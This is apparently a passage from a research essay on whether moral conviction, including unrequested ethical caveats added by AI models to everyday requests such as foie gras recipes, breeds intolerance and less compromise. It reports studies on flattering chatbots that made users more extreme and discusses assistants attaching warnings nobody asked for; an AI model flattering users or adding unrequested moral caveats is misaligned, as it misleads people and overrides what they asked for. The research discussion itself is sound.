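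| Reaction to the other party | Moralizing politics | Party loyalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hesitating to date its supporters | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Blocking friends on social media who praise it | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Getting angry just thinking about it | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Making fun of it | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Wearing political clothing in the hope of upsetting it | 0.19 | 0.19 |

People who moralized politics also rated the two parties further apart on a warmth scale, a standard measure of affective polarization. The difference was 0.13, compared with 0.41 for party loyalty. Moralizing therefore seems to matter less than loyalty for how people feel about the parties, but more for whether they mock the other side.

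These figures compare someone who answers "not at all" to every question with someone who answers "very much" to every question, which is the largest possible difference. Moving up one answer on all eleven issues, say from "slightly" to "moderately", is a quarter of that difference. It would raise someone's predicted hesitation about dating opponents by about 0.05, a fifth of the gap between "never" and "rarely". Moving up one answer on only one issue would raise it by a fiftieth of that gap or less.

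The analysis is correlational too. Some people choose high ratings on every scale, which would produce a link between moralizing and anger even if neither affected the other. This is less of a problem for the warmth ratings because they depend on the difference between two answers. Hostility could also cause conviction, as it seemed to in the surveys of the 2012 and 2020 elections. *The Moral Roots of Partisan Division* does address one rival explanation, strength of party loyalty, in its appendix. The link between moralizing and these reactions was about as strong among people with weak party loyalties as among those with strong ones.

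### Refusing to compromise

People can dislike each other and still reach a deal, so researchers study willingness to compromise separately from dislike. The political scientist Timothy Ryan found that people who moralize an issue think less of proposed compromises on it and give less support to candidates willing to negotiate. Delton, DeScioli and Ryan adapted economic games to represent political bargaining and found that participants who held their positions with moral conviction bargained more aggressively and compromised less with someone they thought disagreed with them. In both lines of research, participants already had their convictions, so these results are also correlational.

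Fair procedures may not settle such disputes either. Bauman and Skitka gave some participants, but not others, a say in how a group divided a donation to charity. The charity's aims either matched or opposed each participant's view of abortion. Participants with strong moral conviction about abortion judged the fairness of the decision only by whether the charity was on their side. Friends can usually choose a restaurant by voting, but a friend who thinks the restaurant's main dish is cruel may not feel bound by the result.

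The best evidence that moralizing an issue reduces compromise is the randomized hiring experiment by Kodapanakkal and colleagues. The moral message raised moral conviction by 0.55 standard deviations and lowered the share of the payoff that people offered an opponent by 0.16. Other measures were less consistent. Readers of the moral message were more willing than readers of the neutral description to work with a manager who refused to compromise (d = 0.15), but they didn't differ significantly from readers of the practical message in their support for a candidate willing to compromise.

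These figures allow a rough illustration of what a much smaller rise in conviction might do. Suppose that many caveats together raised people's moral conviction about some topic by 0.1 standard deviations. If conviction alone caused the loss of compromise, and the two changed in proportion, the effect on compromise would be:

0.1 × (−0.16 ÷ 0.55) ≈ −0.03 standard deviations

This is an illustration, not an estimate, because there are good reasons to doubt both assumptions. The moral message also increased opposition to the algorithm by 0.78 standard deviations, which could itself have made people less willing to compromise. The practical message allows a crude check on proportionality. It lowered moral conviction by 0.20, so compromise should have risen by about 0.06, but it didn't rise. The effect on compromise is also uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −0.30 to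 −0.02, so the illustrative figure could be anywhere from almost zero to about −0.05.

Nobody would notice a friend becoming 0.03 standard deviations less willing to compromise. If you compared a random person from a population that had shifted this much with one from a population that hadn't, the first would be less willing to compromise about 51 times in 100. But a small shift in the average can change how many people are at the extreme. Suppose willingness to compromise follows a bell curve and the least willing 10 percent of people refuse any deal. If everyone became 0.03 standard deviations less willing, that share would rise to about 10.5 percent, which is about half a million more people in a country of 100 million adults.

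Whether that matters depends on the issue they won't compromise on. Half a million more people who won't negotiate over a budget could change an election, while the same number refusing to sit at a table where foie gras is served would mostly cause tension at meals. The calculation is also based on the assumptions that everyone's conviction rises, that the rise lasts, and that nothing else in people's lives counteracts it.

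### Results that seem to contradict the link

Bizumic, Kenny and colleagues (2017), in *Are the ethnically tolerant free of discrimination, prejudice and political intolerance?*, found no relationship between moral conviction and prejudice. They mainly studied people who are unusually tolerant of other ethnic groups. According to Heterodox Academy, an organisation that promotes open debate in universities, the research comprised four studies. In the first two, with 224 and 283 Australians, ethnically tolerant people saw supporters of mandatory detention for asylum seekers as an out-group and discriminated against them.

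Skitka and colleagues reply that Bizumic and colleagues didn't take into account whether participants agreed or disagreed with the people they were judging. In the chair experiment, for example, strong conviction brought supporters of abortion rights closer to the other student and kept opponents further away. A researcher who combined the two groups could have found no relationship between conviction and distance, even though conviction mattered in both. The reply is persuasive as long as the Australian samples included a good number of people on each side, since otherwise there would have been few opposing effects to cancel out. The main finding about detention fits the wider pattern, because people who were tolerant of ethnic differences were intolerant of those whose values they rejected.

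*Green and Good?* is a harder case because it reports a preregistered experiment that randomly assigned moral messages. 715 American adults read a short statement about climate change. Most then read a moral argument based on care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority or purity. Each of these messages was under 100 words, which makes them closer to an assistant's caveat than most messages in this research. Participants then rated how angry or disgusted they felt at people on the other side of the issue, and how happy they would be to have such a person in a role such as their children's teacher.

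Moral messages that matched a reader's own values did not, on the whole, worsen views of the out-group, although the researchers had expected them to. Which message people read explained only 0.2 percent of the variation in outrage and 0.5 percent of the variation in the wish for contact, and both effects could easily be due to chance.

But these averages combine opposite effects. Compared with the basic statement, the fairness message made extremely liberal participants more willing to have contact with people on the other side and conservatives less willing. The researchers hadn't predicted this result, and it came from one of many combinations they tested, so it needs replication. If it is real, a single moral remark can make some readers more tolerant and others less, and an average across all users would show no effect.

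The lack of an average effect is weaker evidence than it may seem. With about 120 people per message, the experiment would probably have missed an effect smaller than about 0.35 standard deviations. The effect on compromise in the hiring experiment was less than half that size. The averages also imply that more than four in five participants already had strong moral convictions about the environment. The researchers measured conviction only before the messages, so the experiment can't show whether the messages moralized anything. Still, the result makes it less likely that a brief moral message about a familiar subject causes a large rise in hostility.

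### Does the link hold for food, dating and hobbies?

Nearly all this evidence concerns politics. People who moralize abortion know that there is an opposing side with its own party, churches and slogans, whereas few people associate support for foie gras with any party.

There is reason to expect some of the link to carry over. According to Skitka and colleagues, moral conviction leads to intolerance because people see their moral views as facts that apply to everyone. That explanation isn't specific to politics. Bauman and Helzer add that people judge others more by their moral character than by their friendliness or ability, and readily infer character from a single choice. If a man orders foie gras on a first date, a woman who regards it as a matter of taste will conclude only that he likes rich food, but one who regards it as a moral matter may infer that he is indifferent to suffering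 and draw conclusions about how he might treat her.

But moral conviction alone isn't enough for this inference. Bauman and Helzer suggest that people blame character most when someone breaks a rule that everybody knows. Someone who orders foie gras in a restaurant that serves it has broken no such rule, and the woman may well assume that he has never thought about whether eating it is wrong. She may also have met many kind people who eat it. Abortion opponents who seldom discuss the subject with supporters have fewer chances to learn that kind people disagree with them.

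The level of conviction may matter too. Someone who develops a slight moral concern about board games may treat other players the same as before, because intolerance might begin only once a concern feels important. The political studies can't settle this, since they mostly cover issues on which many people already hold moderate or strong convictions.

Research on ordinary habits has so far measured moralization but not tolerance. In the experiment on sleep aids, moralization rose by about 0.2 standard deviations, judging by figures in *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm*. Some of that rise might have come from answering the same questions twice, which the experiment could not rule out because every group read about harm or protection. The experiment did not measure whether participants would date, hire or live with someone who took melatonin.

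Some everyday subjects are probably riskier than others. A moral remark about hunting, home-schooling or large cars could draw on existing hostility because, unlike knitting or pastry, these subjects are already linked to people's politics. People can also avoid many everyday disagreements, because friends can order different dishes, while a country can have only one abortion law. This is harder for couples who share a kitchen and for parents who have to agree on what their children eat.

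### One set of morals for everyone, or two camps

The effect of ethical caveats on a society depends on who accepts them. If nearly everyone accepts the same caveat, people disagree less but treat more of life as a moral matter. If some groups accept it and others reject it, they disagree more.

Suppose a country has two political groups of equal size. The table shows how often two randomly chosen people would disagree about whether foie gras is wrong, given the percentage in each group who object to it. All the numbers are invented.

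| Objectors in each group | Disagreement within a group | Disagreement between groups | Disagreement overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% and 10% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% and 90% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 80% and 20% | 32% | 68% | 50% |

Even when everyone is equally receptive to a caveat, disagreement rises before it falls as the caveat persuades more people. If a tenth of the country objects to foie gras at first, disagreement peaks when half the country objects and returns to its starting level when nine tenths do. By then, somebody who likes foie gras meets an objector nine times in ten, up from one in ten.

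Agreement of this kind also becomes oppressive if it spreads to many subjects. Suppose nine tenths of people shared a moral view on each of 20 everyday matters, and dissent on each matter was independent of dissent on the others. People would quarrel less about each matter than in an evenly divided country, but 88 percent of them (1 − 0.9²⁰) would be in the disapproved minority on at least one, and would have reason to hide that from their neighbours.

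The last row of the table has as much overall disagreement as the second, but in the last row people mostly agree with their own side and disagree with the other. A menu then gives them one more reason to distrust political opponents, so this outcome is more likely than the second to increase affective polarization. It is also quite plausible, since models' moral judgments are closer to those of liberals, people differ in how far they trust AI, and the fairness message about climate had opposite effects on liberals and conservatives. Assistants that adapted their moral remarks to each user's politics might provoke less reactance but would push the groups further apart.

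Neither outcome is inevitable. If most people ignore the caveats, the first row will stay roughly as it is.

### AI that brings people together

Assistants might also reduce division, and some evidence for this is stronger than the evidence that their caveats increase division. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published experiments with a language model they called the Habermas Machine. Members of small groups in Britain wrote down their opinions on a political question. The model drafted statements that the whole group might endorse, members criticized the draft they liked best, and the model revised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

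The Habermas Machine differs from an assistant that adds caveats in ways that probably matter. It worked from what participants had written, took account of the minority's objections and showed everyone the same statement. A diner reads an assistant's caveat alone, and the caveat raises a concern the diner hadn't mentioned. Tessler and colleagues also studied people's positions, not their moral conviction. A group can agree about a policy and also become more convinced that it is a moral matter.

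People can also become more tolerant without agreeing. In an experiment Argyle and colleagues published in 2023, an AI model suggested more considerate wording to people arguing online about gun control. The conversations improved, although people's opinions on guns didn't change. An assistant could do the same for someone writing to a relative about Christmas dinner.

Later work on flattery is less encouraging. Rathje and colleagues reported in 2025 that brief conversations with a flattering chatbot made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the flattering one. In the 2026 experiments by Cheng and colleagues, advice that took people's side in a quarrel made them less willing to make peace. So an assistant that never criticizes anyone may also make people less tolerant, and developers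 could worsen this problem by removing every moral challenge from its replies.

The content of an assistant's moral remark may therefore matter more than whether it makes one. *People believe political opponents accept blatant moral wrongs, fueling partisan divides* (2024) reports that Americans overestimate how many of their political opponents approve of things nearly everyone condemns, such as embezzlement. Learning that just one opponent condemned such wrongs made people more willing to work with opponents and much less likely to dehumanize them. This moral information is short enough to fit in a caveat, but it reminds people of values they share with their opponents.

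By the same reasoning, an assistant that told a diner "many people who eat foie gras also care about animals" might both raise a moral question and reduce hostility. Nobody seems to have tested a remark like this on an everyday topic. Participants in the experiments on AI and division had also agreed to discuss politics, so the results don't show what happens when an assistant tries to reduce hostility in a conversation about food.

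### When moralization is a good thing

Less moral conviction would not always make a better society. Skitka and colleagues cite an analysis of 21 data sets, covering 40 issues and 39,085 cases, in which people with stronger moral conviction about a cause or candidate were more likely to vote or take part in activism. The link was equally strong on the left and the right. During a refugee crisis in Hungary, people with stronger moral convictions about the crisis did more voluntary work, such as helping in shelters and collecting donations. These findings are also correlational, but they suggest that moral conviction can lead people to help strangers as well as to avoid sitting next to opponents.

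Conviction also makes people harder to intimidate. Skitka and colleagues describe experiments in which people with strong moral convictions resisted pressure to agree with a majority, even in public. Reformers need this quality, because most people usually think at first that reformers are making a fuss about nothing. Many societies used to treat a husband's violence towards his wife as a private family matter, and smoking next to a colleague as a harmless habit. People who insisted that these were moral questions were right to be intolerant of both.

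Strong moral conviction doesn't show that a cause is just. Some of the same research found that people with strong convictions about a defendant's guilt thought his death was equally fair whether he died after a trial or a vigilante killed him. *The Problem with Morality*, a review of the harm that moral attitudes can do, argues that morality also changes what people believe is true and what they consider dangerous. For example, a parent who has come to see sugar as immoral may overestimate how much harm one birthday cake will do.

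So it would help to distinguish warranted moralization from unwarranted. We could start by asking whether the matter seriously affects someone who hasn't agreed to it, rather than whether the moral view is popular, a test abolitionists would have failed. Passive smoking and drunk driving meet the first test, but putting pineapple on pizza and spending every weekend painting model soldiers as an adult don't. Foie gras meets it if ducks count as someone. People disagree about foie gras partly because they disagree about that, which is plainly a moral question and not a confusion about taste.

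Ethical caveats also need to be accurate and consistent. A caveat that blames air travel for a holiday's emissions is unwarranted if the train would have emitted as much. An assistant that mentions force-feeding whenever a user asks about foie gras, but never mentions how farmers raise ordinary chickens, gives users a poor idea of where most animal suffering occurs. Users may come to see foie gras, which they rarely eat, as a moral issue, but not the chicken they usually have for dinner. Applying a consistent standard could justify either more caveats or fewer.

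A matter can pass these tests without justifying blame. *Should governments moralize health?* distinguishes messages that call one behaviour good, which invite praise and admiration, from messages that call another bad, which invite anger and disgust. An assistant could call the mushroom parfait kind without calling foie gras cruel. But sticking to praise may be less of a safeguard than it seems, because people moralized sleep aids whether they read that taking them was harmful or helpful. Someone who admires people for ordering the parfait may also soon think less of people who don't.

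How people come to hold a conviction matters as well as what it is about. Suppose one diner reads that ducks are force-fed to make foie gras, thinks it over and decides that eating it is wrong. Another feels vaguely guilty about eating it after seeing the same sentence under 200 recipes. Repeating a sentence adds no evidence, so the second diner has no more reason to object than the first, and might reasonably want to reconsider on learning where the guilt came from. Learning where the conviction came from wouldn't change the first diner's mind, because it is based on how the ducks are treated.

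An assistant can't easily tell these two diners apart, and users may not be able to either. In the experiments with moral dilemmas, people followed advice about as readily when it came without reasons as when it came with them. If unrequested caveats work the same way, users will accept both warranted and unwarranted ones, and whoever decides what the assistant says will largely determine which kind they get.
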